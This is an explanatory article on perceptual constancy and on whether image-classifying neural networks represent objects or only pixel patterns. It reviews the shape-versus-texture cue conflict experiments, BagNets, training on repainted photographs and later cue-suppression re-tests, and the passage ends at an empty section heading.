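# Texture bias, viewpoint failures and adversarial examples: do vision networks represent scenes or only images?

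## The difference between tracking an image and tracking a scene

A vision network is a neural network (a program built from many simple units with adjustable connections) that takes an image as input. Most well-known ones name what a photograph shows, and on some tests they do about as well as people. They also make mistakes that people rarely make. A network may identify an animal by the texture of its coat where a person would use its outline, misname a familiar object that lies on its side, or change its answer after an alteration that a person barely notices. Some researchers cite these mistakes as evidence that the networks respond to patterns in images and not to the objects and surfaces they depict. Whether that follows depends on what it takes for a system to respond to an object, which philosophers and psychologists have long debated about animals and people.

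A visual system might respond to the proximal stimulus or to distal properties. The proximal stimulus is the pattern that reaches the sensor, such as the light on the retina or, for a network, the grid of pixel values. Distal properties belong to the objects or surfaces in the scene, and include shape, size, material and position.

### One ellipse, many objects

A round coin 24 millimetres across, 60 centimetres from the eye and tilted 60 degrees away from facing it, projects an ellipse twice as wide as it is tall. For a small object at a fair distance, the projected width is roughly *w*/*D* and the projected height roughly *h* cos *θ*/*D*, where *w* and *h* are the object's real width and height, *D* is its distance and *θ* its tilt. For the coin, these are 0.04 and 0.02. At the same distance, an oval disc of 24 by 12 millimetres facing the eye gives the same two numbers, as does an oval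 of 24 by 17 millimetres tilted 45 degrees. A round disc of 48 millimetres at 1.2 metres with the coin's tilt also gives them. The ellipse alone can't determine the object's width, height, distance and tilt, because it provides only two measurements for these four unknowns.

Optics determines which image a scene produces, but infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced any given two-dimensional image. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr call this the inverse projection problem in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*. On the standard account in vision science, the visual system recovers the scene by relying on assumptions that usually hold. Their example is the perception of greys. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both how much light falls on the surface and how much of it the surface reflects, so a white wall in shadow can send out as little light as a grey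 one in the sun. According to one theory, the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white and scales the rest to it. When that assumption is false, the result is an illusion. A system that recovers properties of a scene in this way will therefore make rather systematic errors, so a mistake alone is poor evidence that a system represents only images.

Better evidence comes from perceptual constancy, the capacity to treat a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus varies. Someone who turns the coin between their fingers still sees it as round, although the ellipse on the retina widens and narrows. Experimenters can also look for constancy in animals that cannot report what they see. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher quote a summary of such research on frogs. Early investigators believed that certain cells in the frog's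 retina, nicknamed bug detectors, triggered feeding whenever a small dark spot moved across the retina. Later experiments separated the size of the spot from the size of the object that cast it. The frogs responded to the size of the object, usually ignoring small spots cast by large, distant objects but responding to large spots cast by small, nearby ones.

Green's *Structure Constancy* distinguishes two ways of responding to a property "as the same". A system has weak constancy for shape if it attributes roundness to a coin seen face on and again to the coin when it is tilted. It has strong constancy if it also represents that two things share the property, or that one thing has kept it through the change. An ordinary image classifier takes one picture and returns one label, so it has no output that can express a comparison, and its labels could reveal at most weak constancy. A chat model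 that accepts two pictures at once can at least answer a question about whether the objects in them have the same shape.

### Burge's threshold

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Perception* (2010; translated into Portuguese by Barcellos, 2026) that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has perceptual constancies. By perception he means a state that is by its nature accurate or inaccurate about something in the environment. He distinguishes this from mere information registration, in which a state correlates with some condition, depends causally on it, and perhaps serves a biological function by doing so. Plants register light, and a water pump registers the water level. Calling these states accurate adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions the correlation, the cause and the function.

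Burge does not think that complex computation is enough for representation. Some animals wander away from home along a winding path and then return in nearly a straight line, because their nervous systems keep a running total of the effort of each step and the strain that each turn puts on the joints. Burge denies that this computation represents space if all its inputs are bodily signals of this kind. Bees and spiders do perceive in his sense, because their visual systems have constancies, which separate what is particular to the stimulation of the receptors from what belongs to a specific feature of the surroundings. He offers the claim that there is no perception without constancy mainly as an empirical conjecture about the sensory systems that now exist. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he gives the motive behind it, which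 is that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

Ganson and colleagues object to Burge's use of constancy as the threshold for perception. When the two eyes turn inward to fix on a nearby point, their angles geometrically determine how far away it is. Ganson and colleagues argue that seeing distance this way is clearly perception, yet needs no constancy mechanism. Burge had classed it as a constancy of distance because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away although they stimulate the eye differently. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists posit no such mechanism. They add that if any stability under changing stimulation counts as a constancy, then a drinker who still tastes the juniper in very slightly diluted gin has one too, and the threshold no longer excludes the senses Burge meant it to exclude.

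Burge would probably answer with a distinction from his paper. All sensory systems filter out noise, and many average over their receptors, but he does not count this as constancy. In a constancy, the changes that the system tolerates depend on the attribute being perceived. A change of lighting, for example, matters to perceiving lightness in a way that it does not matter to perceiving shape. He holds that the non-perceptual senses tend to tolerate much the same changes whatever the attribute. He declines to define the difference in more basic terms and leaves it to the sciences, which explain some sensory capacities by states that can be accurate and others without such states.

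That division of labour seems reasonable for bees, but it helps less with artificial networks, because there is no settled science of network perception to appeal to. If a network still labels a photograph "teapot" after it has been slightly blurred, one could call this filtering or the beginnings of a constancy. We have to judge by which changes the network tolerates and whether those changes correspond to properties of the scene.

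### The weaker criterion

Many philosophers and most neuroscientists require less of a representation than Burge does. On the simplest informational view, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The usual objection is that this leaves no room for error. Adams and Maher give the example of a fossil Megalosaurus thigh bone, whose size and shape carry information about the original bone. The fossil cannot be mistaken about that bone, though people can misread it. On teleological theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because the state misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. Most of these theories derive the function from natural selection, but some allow learning to supply it. They are therefore easy to extend to networks, where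 training might supply the function.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack observes in *The physics of representation* (2020) that when researchers in his field say neurons represent a feature, they usually mean that the neurons' activity varies systematically with it. He argues that the internal states of vision networks meet this standard and also help produce the networks' answers. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat, which has 1,542,984 pixels that can each take 256 values. The number of possible pictures of that size is therefore 256 to the power of 1,542,984, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. No system could learn a separate response to each one, so Poldrack concludes that a system that copes with new pictures must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

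The argument shows that a successful network exploits regularities rather than memorising pictures, but it doesn't show that those regularities concern objects. Photographs also have their own regularities, such as the way neighbouring pixels vary together in a patch of fur, and a network could do fairly well using only those.

The same difficulty arises for animals, where it is called the distality problem. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains it with a toad. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain fire when a worm crawls past. Their function is to respond to worms, but it is equally to respond to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since that is how they respond to worms. Neither the information the cells carry nor their function determines which of the two they represent. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*,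 list this among the main problems for purely informational theories.

One solution appeals to constancy. If a state occurs in response to many very different retinal patterns that share only the object that causes them, then it seems arbitrary to say that the state is about any one of the patterns. Peter Schulte proposed this solution and defended it against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022). A critic can still say that the state is about a long disjunction, "this pattern or that one or that one". Schulte answers that the object is a better candidate for the content because it is a simpler, less disjunctive cause. Garson finds this ad hoc and prefers a reply from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argues that an animal that can learn keeps adding to the patterns that trigger the state, so no fixed list of patterns could give the state's content.

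The dispute suggests a fairly definite way to test a network, using images unlike any it met in training that still show the same distal property and contain enough evidence of it. A network that tracks the object should still succeed on these images, while one that has learned a list of patterns, however long, should fail on any that fall outside the list.

### What a network learns from labelled photographs

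Vision networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The version used in most studies has 1,000 categories and more than a million training pictures. The network receives a picture as an array of numbers and returns a score for each category. A training program compares the scores with the human label and slightly adjusts the network's connections so that the right category would score higher next time. After many passes through the collection, researchers measure how often the network correctly classifies photographs it was not trained on.

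Networks differ in how they turn pixels into scores. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters across its whole input, and each filter takes a weighted average over a small region at a time. Between layers, the network typically sets low values to zero and pools neighbouring results, so units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so distant parts of an object can affect each other from the first layer on. A vision-language model takes both images and text. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from captioned pictures to match an image with the text that fits it. Others are chat models that convert an image into a form that a language model can process along with the words of a question.

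Training on labels adjusts a network only to reduce its error in predicting the label. Anything in a picture that predicts the word "teapot" helps, such as the arrangement of spout and handle, the gloss of the glaze or a tablecloth underneath. These features occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on any of them will often be right, and its correct answers don't show which one it used. Poldrack describes the same problem in brain research. A picture of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. From that response alone, the area could be a detector of landscapes, edges or computer screens. Neuroscientists found out which by separating the features of the stimulus and presenting lines of various widths and orientations alone. The 2018 experiment that set shape against texture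 applied the same strategy to networks.

Researchers can also test constancy by asking a model about it directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 vision-language models on 236 tasks, most of which used photographs or videos. Mean accuracy was 72% on shape constancy, 59% on colour and 58% on size. Overall accuracy was higher in larger models, by about 12 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90%, but they date from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Newer models still raise the same problem of interpretation. Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have functional constancy, a real invariance to physical changes, or only a correlational kind that comes from wide coverage in the training data. They suspect that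 models can solve the shape tasks with simple geometric shortcuts. A model that has read that plates are round, for example, can give the right answer about a plate seen at a slant without recovering its shape from the picture.

Human constancy is incomplete. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle, 2019) reviews experiments that asked people about tilted or distant objects. When asked how an object looked, people tended to report a shape or size shifted somewhat from the real one toward the projected image. When asked what the object was really like, they got it right or overcorrected. It would therefore be odd to demand perfect constancy of a network.

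### Three readings of the failures

Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures of round discs from pictures of oval ones well. It is then shown photographs of a tilted coin and an upright oval token that project exactly the same ellipse. The rest of each photograph has to differ, because any ordinary classifier would give the same answer for identical pixels. Here, the grain of the table top and the shadows show which object is tilted.

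The network may respond only to the pattern in the image and represent nothing in the scene. If so, it should give the same answer for the coin and the token, because both produce the same ellipse, regardless of cues from the table and shadows. It should recognize tilted coins as round only to the extent that its training images included similar ellipses labelled "round", and its errors should depend on how much the pixels of a new image differ from those of the training images.

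A second possibility is that the network has constancies, but narrower ones than people have. It would tell the coin from the token at moderate tilts, even in combinations of tilt, distance and background that were not in its training data, but fail beyond some limit. We should be able to state that limit in terms of the scene, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum light level, and more varied training should widen the range in which the network succeeds.

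On the third reading, the network tracks a real property of objects in the scene, but not the one people use. For example, all the round discs in the training pictures may have been metal and all the oval ones plastic, and the network may have sorted them by material. It would then call the oval token round if it were metal. This looks like the error expected on the first reading, so the examiner also has to vary the metal's appearance to tell the two readings apart. A different lamp moves the highlights and changes the pixel values without changing the metal. The network's answer should stay the same if it tracks the material, and change if it has learned a particular pattern of bright pixels.

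The three readings can each be true of different networks, or of one network for different properties. A single wrong answer is compatible with all three. We can distinguish them by testing which changes alter the network's answer and which do not.

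## The 2018 experiment that set shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks classify images by shape or by texture. They made cue conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but the top prediction from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was "Indian elephant".

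Many researchers at the time thought that convolutional networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels or windows, and parts into whole shapes. A few results did not fit this view well: networks were poor at recognising sketches but good at recognising photographs whose parts had been scrambled. The 2018 experiment and follow-up work through 2020 made texture bias a standard finding about networks trained on ImageNet. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) notes that some later networks classify images by shape more often.

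### Taking texture away, then replacing it

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, clock and bottle. They tested four convolutional networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The researchers replaced any photograph that at least one network misclassified, so all four could recognise every object in its normal form.

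The researchers tested whether networks relied on texture by removing it from photographs. People and networks both recognised nearly all the photographs when they were only turned grey, which leaves shape and texture in place. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was wider still for line drawings that showed only the edges.

These failures suggest that the networks needed texture, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that the strangeness of the pictures could also explain them, whatever cue the networks normally used. The networks had learned from natural photographs, which look nothing like black shapes or thin lines on white, and networks tend to perform poorly after any large change in the statistics of their input.

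The cue conflict images were meant to avoid this problem, because they contain plenty of texture, but from the wrong category. The researchers collected 48 texture pictures, three per category, which all four networks also classified correctly. For animals, these were typically patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no such texture, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side.

They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, which itself relies on a trained convolutional network. A program adjusts a new image so that the network's activity at each location roughly matches its activity for the object photograph, which preserves the layout of the contours. It also makes the correlations between the network's filters, pooled over the whole image regardless of location, roughly match those for the texture picture. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings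 of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix gives 200), followed by a patch of visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, since the networks pass information in one direction only. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them to choose the category they saw and said that no answer was right or wrong. Ten people completed the whole set under these instructions. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials.

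### The shape bias score

The researchers summarised the answers in one number. If *S* is the number of cue conflict images that an observer classifies by shape, and *T* the number that the observer classifies by texture, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict, and gives the shape category for 150 of them and the texture category for 530. Its shape bias is 150/680, or about 22%. The calculation leaves out the other 520 answers, which match neither cue, because calling the elephant-skinned cat a boat doesn't show which cue influences the network more.

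However, the score then does not measure how often the network recognised either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with another that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. The score can also rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues also criticise the restriction to 16 categories. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000, so a network whose first answer is "rabbit" may be counted as having answered "cat" if it ranked "cat" highest among the permitted options.

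In practice, many answers are discarded. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their own ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

Even with that caveat, the difference between people and networks was very large. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. AlexNet's relatively high score fell to 25.3% when Geirhos and colleagues later tested a version built with different software. A much deeper network, a very compact one, and one trained on a different collection of photographs were also biased towards texture.

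Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to two new groups of ten to check whether the first group had answered by shape only because they guessed that the experimenters wanted it. People told to answer by shape did almost exactly what the first group had done. Among people told to ignore the shape and answer by texture, most of the answers that matched either cue still matched the shape. The researchers concluded that people find it very hard to disregard shape.

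Another explanation is that the textures were hard to recognise. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data from the texture group and found that its members had named the right texture in only 14.2% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing. Both explanations may be partly true. Other researchers have since criticised the images and the answer icons, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suggests that the icons may have favoured shape. The low figure for texture makes 95.9% an unreliable measure of how strongly people prefer shape to an equally visible texture. The difficulty of the textures explains less about the networks' answers, since the networks recognised the textures fairly often and still had trouble with the shapes.

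### How far small patches go

One reason networks trained to recognise objects neglect their shape may be that ImageNet doesn't require it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that shape isn't necessary by building BagNets, networks that cannot use an object's overall shape.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its larger filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that no unit receives information from more than a small square of the image. For each square, the network scores the evidence for each of the 1,000 categories. It then averages these scores over all the squares and picks the category with the highest average. The squares' relative positions make no difference. Brendel and Bethge remark that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph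 of one.

The input images measure 224 by 224 pixels. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the BagNet's five best guesses included the right category 87.6% of the time. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, which isn't limited to small squares. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

Brendel and Bethge could also see which squares contributed most to an answer. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. They identified book jackets mainly by printed text, which led them to confuse book jackets with T-shirts and websites.

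Local patches are sufficient for classification, but ordinary networks may also use other information, and the evidence varies between networks. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a program that keeps local features but destroys their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. They also blanked out patches of an image separately and then together. If a network merely adds up local evidence, the effect of removing several patches together should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNet-50, distant parts of the image interacted more. Those networks seem to have used larger arrangements of features to some degree, even though their shape bias was low.

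### The same network on repainted photographs

If ImageNet allows networks to succeed by using texture, then a training set that makes texture useless should produce a different result. Geirhos and colleagues made such a set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Two lemurs might appear in the brushwork of different artists, so the local pattern no longer predicted the label, but the outlines mostly survived. The researchers used a different style-transfer method for the training pictures than for the cue conflict images, so that a network couldn't succeed on the cue conflict images just by learning the quirks of one program.

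Tests with BagNets confirmed that the new set lacked most of the useful local information. The version limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on the repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained and tested on the repainted photographs reached 79.0%.

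That ResNet-50 then took the cue conflict test. Its shape bias was 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet.

The comparison rules out one explanation of texture bias, that the architecture of convolutional networks prevents them from classifying by shape. Architecture may still have some influence. Training on the repainted photographs heavily penalises reliance on texture, so the result shows only that a network can be pushed towards shape, not that it would come to rely on shape when trained on any realistic set of images. On ordinary photographs, the retrained network's first answer was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets together and then on ordinary photographs alone raised accuracy to 76.7%.

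Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on repainted photographs also coped better with noise and many other distortions, and credited their greater use of shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on a smaller set of 20 categories. One network was trained with repainted photographs and another with drawings of the edges alone. The edge-trained network gave more shape answers, 46 out of 100 against 34, but averaged only 62.0% accuracy on distorted photographs, compared with 77.6% for the network trained with repainted photographs and 64.7% for one trained normally. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the robustness came from the variety of styles and that shape bias was only a by-product. This weakens the idea that a higher shape bias means more human vision in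 general.

### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues asked which features of normal training make networks rely on texture more than shape. They first tested whether shape is harder for a network to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of many small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Fs. Some networks had to name the large letter, others the small one. Both architectures learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

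Hermann and colleagues then tested augmentation, the standard practice of randomly altering training photographs to add variety. The usual method cuts out a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and enlarges it. A network trained this way is often shown an animal's flank or ear but not the whole animal, so the outline becomes a less reliable guide than the fur. When they used a fixed central crop instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also rose in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

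Other alterations make texture less reliable. Hermann and colleagues distorted colours, blurred the photographs and added noise, which resemble the changes of lighting and focus that people meet every day. The effects added up, as these results for ResNet-50 show:

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
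| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score reflects better recognition of shape as well as worse recognition of texture. The training set contained no repainted pictures.

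The training objective, meaning the task a network is trained on, had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues took networks trained without category labels, kept their convolutional layers fixed, and trained only the final layers to name ImageNet categories. One of the label-free tasks was to tell whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. AlexNet's shape bias was 47.0% after this task and 29.8% after ordinary training, mostly because the network recognised fewer textures after the rotation task. Its texture answers fell from 41.2% to 24.3%, while its shape answers rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%.

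Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to respond similarly to differently altered copies of the same photograph. It raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 37.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the gain. Changing the architecture had a smaller effect. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, the operation vision transformers rely on, scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original.

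Hermann and colleagues concluded that the difference between people and these networks may lie mainly in the data they receive. That fits their results well, as long as "data" includes everything engineers choose to do to a picture before it reaches the network, such as cropping and blurring.

### Shape information below the output

So far all the evidence concerns the network's final answer. A network could represent an animal's shape in its inner layers and still label the image by its texture. To test for this, Hermann and colleagues fed cue conflict images to networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the activity of a chosen layer. They trained one linear classifier to read the shape category from this activity and another to read the texture category, without changing the network.

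Given the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of test images and the texture in 65.6%. Given ResNet-50's output just before the final pooling step, it identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would give 6.25%. In both networks, the classifier identified shape less accurately from later layers. The networks therefore had a good deal of information about shape that they did not use for their answers, and they lost some of it in those later layers.

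How much this proves depends on what one requires of a representation. The pixels also contain all the image's information about shape, yet nobody would say that a pixel array represents cats. A linear classifier is too simple to do much recognition of its own, so its success suggests that the network had put shape into a more usable form. But the classifier was trained with shape labels and might have relied on activity that plays no part in the network's own decisions. Poldrack's standard also requires internal states to help produce the network's answers, and the classifier's success does not show that they do.

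Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, left its filters unchanged, and used repainted photographs to retrain only the settings that rescale and shift each filter's output. On 400 cue conflict images, the number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130. They inferred that the network had already learned features for shape but gave them little weight. This seems broadly right, but rescaling the early layers also changes what the later ones compute, so some of those features may have been new.

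What counts as shape in such experiments can be little more than local contour. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage respond alike to two images that share a shape but differ in texture. They estimated 349 units for shape and 692 for texture, and 536 and 477 after training on Stylized-ImageNet. However, the same method attributed 276 shape units to a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can contain a bit of contour but not the outline of a cat. A sizeable part of the 349 may therefore also reflect local contour, or units the method would count even in a network that encoded no shape.

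Islam and colleagues obtained stronger evidence about whole outlines. They froze a network and trained a small add-on to mark which pixels belong to an object, using only the network's activity. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the marked pixels had a 79.8% overlap with the true regions. Training the whole system for this task raised the overlap only to 82.2%, and a network with random connections gave 58.0%. When they repainted the test photographs, the score for the ImageNet network dropped to 45.7%. Some of the drop may be due to the add-on having learned from normal photographs, but the network still seems to have found the edges of objects partly through the textures on either side.

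The network's preference for texture in its final answer is therefore compatible with some internal representation of shape. A preference for shape would not settle whether the network represents distal properties either. Style transfer changes the cat's surface pattern but leaves its contours in the same place in the image, so a system that had only memorised flat outlines could get a high shape bias. Showing that an observer tracks the shape of the animal itself would require testing it with views of the cat from different angles.

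## Re-tests of the texture finding by other methods

The 2018 experiment made shape and texture compete, so its result depends on whether the images favored one cue over the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the images did favor one, and measure the use of each cue separately. Two other groups have also built new tests. All three groups consider the shape bias score a poor guide to how well a network uses shape, but their tests measure different things.

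### Three faults in the cue conflict images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue conflict test has three faults. First, style transfer carries over more than texture. When it gives a boat the texture of a chair, it also copies colours and fragments of contour, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair's outline. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from everywhere in the image therefore gets more evidence for the texture category. Third, the answer icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape when they were unsure.

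Kim and colleagues found evidence for the first fault. The categories that networks recognised well by their stylised shapes tended to be the ones they recognised well from edge drawings, but not from silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images seems to be mostly local contour. Success with the stylised textures was also somewhat correlated with success on pictures of pure shape. When 22 people tried to name both categories in each image, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

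Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect of the background by showing 86 networks a version of the cue conflict images with texture only inside the object's outline. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, by about as much as training on repainted photographs raises it on the original images. Their version of the score also accounts for the total number of shape answers a network gives. Removing the background texture also makes the outline easier to see, so the new scores aren't necessarily the fair ones. Still, a large part of the measured texture bias depended on the background.

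### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue in ordinary photographs and measured an observer's accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of its accuracy on the originals. If a network names 90% of the originals correctly and 72% of the altered photographs, it retains 80% of its accuracy.

They disrupted shape by patch shuffling, which cuts a photograph into a grid of squares and shuffles them. Squares from a 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, so many parts of an object stay whole but their arrangement, or global shape, is broken up. Squares from a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, which also breaks up the contours of the parts, or local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths out fur or grain but keeps strong edges fairly sharp. They removed colour by turning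 the photograph grey.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. They then chose from a list of written names or clicked "not clear". Using written names avoided the problem with the icons. The table shows how much accuracy each observer retained.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
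|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT, a standard vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

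Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. With newer training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so the architecture alone can't explain the weakness. Of the models tested, CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

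The subject of the training images also affected which features the networks used. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images depended much more on texture. A field or a residential area seen from above has a characteristic surface pattern but often no characteristic outline. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### How even the comparison is

The smoothing filter removed much less texture than the shuffling removed shape. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The figures of 80% and 28% for ResNet-50 therefore don't show the relative importance of the two cues. Texture also mattered more when the network had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where it retained on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after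 shuffling. Losing local shape still reduced accuracy more than losing texture in 88% of the categories.

Shuffling also adds false straight edges where squares from different places meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied these edges from a shuffled picture onto the original photograph, leaving its contents in place. With an 8 by 8 grid, ResNet-50 scored 54% with only the false edges added and 7% with full shuffling. With a 4 by 4 grid, it scored 81% and 55%. The false edges therefore cannot explain the whole drop, but at the finer grid they may explain about half of it. ConvNeXtV2 was much less affected by them, scoring 91% with only the edges added and 35% with full shuffling. The researchers did not run this check on the 6 by 6 grid that produced the main result.

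The shuffle also damages texture. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets classified photographs well from squares 33 pixels wide, but only about one in forty positions for such a square falls entirely within a single 37-pixel piece of the shuffled image. Shuffling therefore disrupts most of the evidence that even a network limited to local patches would use, whether we call that evidence texture or local shape. The researchers' texture measure could not detect added edges because they capped it at the original photograph's value.

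Many of the newer networks were trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so they may also have been exposed to seams like those in the test images. Of the 11 networks trained on category labels, the seven listed as using CutMix retained between 44% and 73% without local shape, and the other four between 22% and 42%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test may have affected the results. Some of the apparent progress may therefore reflect tolerance of pasted rectangles rather than better use of shape.

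These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but the main conclusion partly holds. Disrupting the local layout of a photograph seriously harms an ordinary ResNet-50's performance, more than false edges alone would. That would be surprising if the network used only fine surface texture.

### Preference and reliance

The suppression test and the cue conflict test also measure different things. The cue conflict test measures preference, the tendency to follow one cue when two disagree. The suppression test measures reliance, which is how much correct answers depend on a cue, by recording the accuracy lost when that cue is removed.

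Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well by its outline or its fur, but always goes by the fur when they disagree. Removing either cue doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the other is enough, so its measured reliance on each is zero. Its shape bias on cue conflict images is also zero, which is the strongest possible preference for texture. ResNet-50 could likewise retain 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs and still favour texture in a conflict. The suppression results show that texture is less necessary than many people had assumed, but they don't rule out a preference for it. The three faults are separate reasons to think that the 2018 images exaggerated that preference.

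Training can also teach a network to favour shape when shape and texture conflict without making it depend more on contours that run across large parts of the image. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports tests of a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted photographs that raises shape bias. When the experimenters shuffled the patches of a photograph, or rotated each patch in place, the network's accuracy fell in much the same way as an ordinary network's.

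People's preference for shape may partly reflect what they find easy to learn, and is not simply a choice of the most informative cue. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave participants objects that they could classify by highly predictive local features. The participants relied on overall shape or colour instead. In one experiment, they could not learn to use the location of a patch or the colour of a segment even after the researchers pointed them out.

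### The same patches in two arrangements

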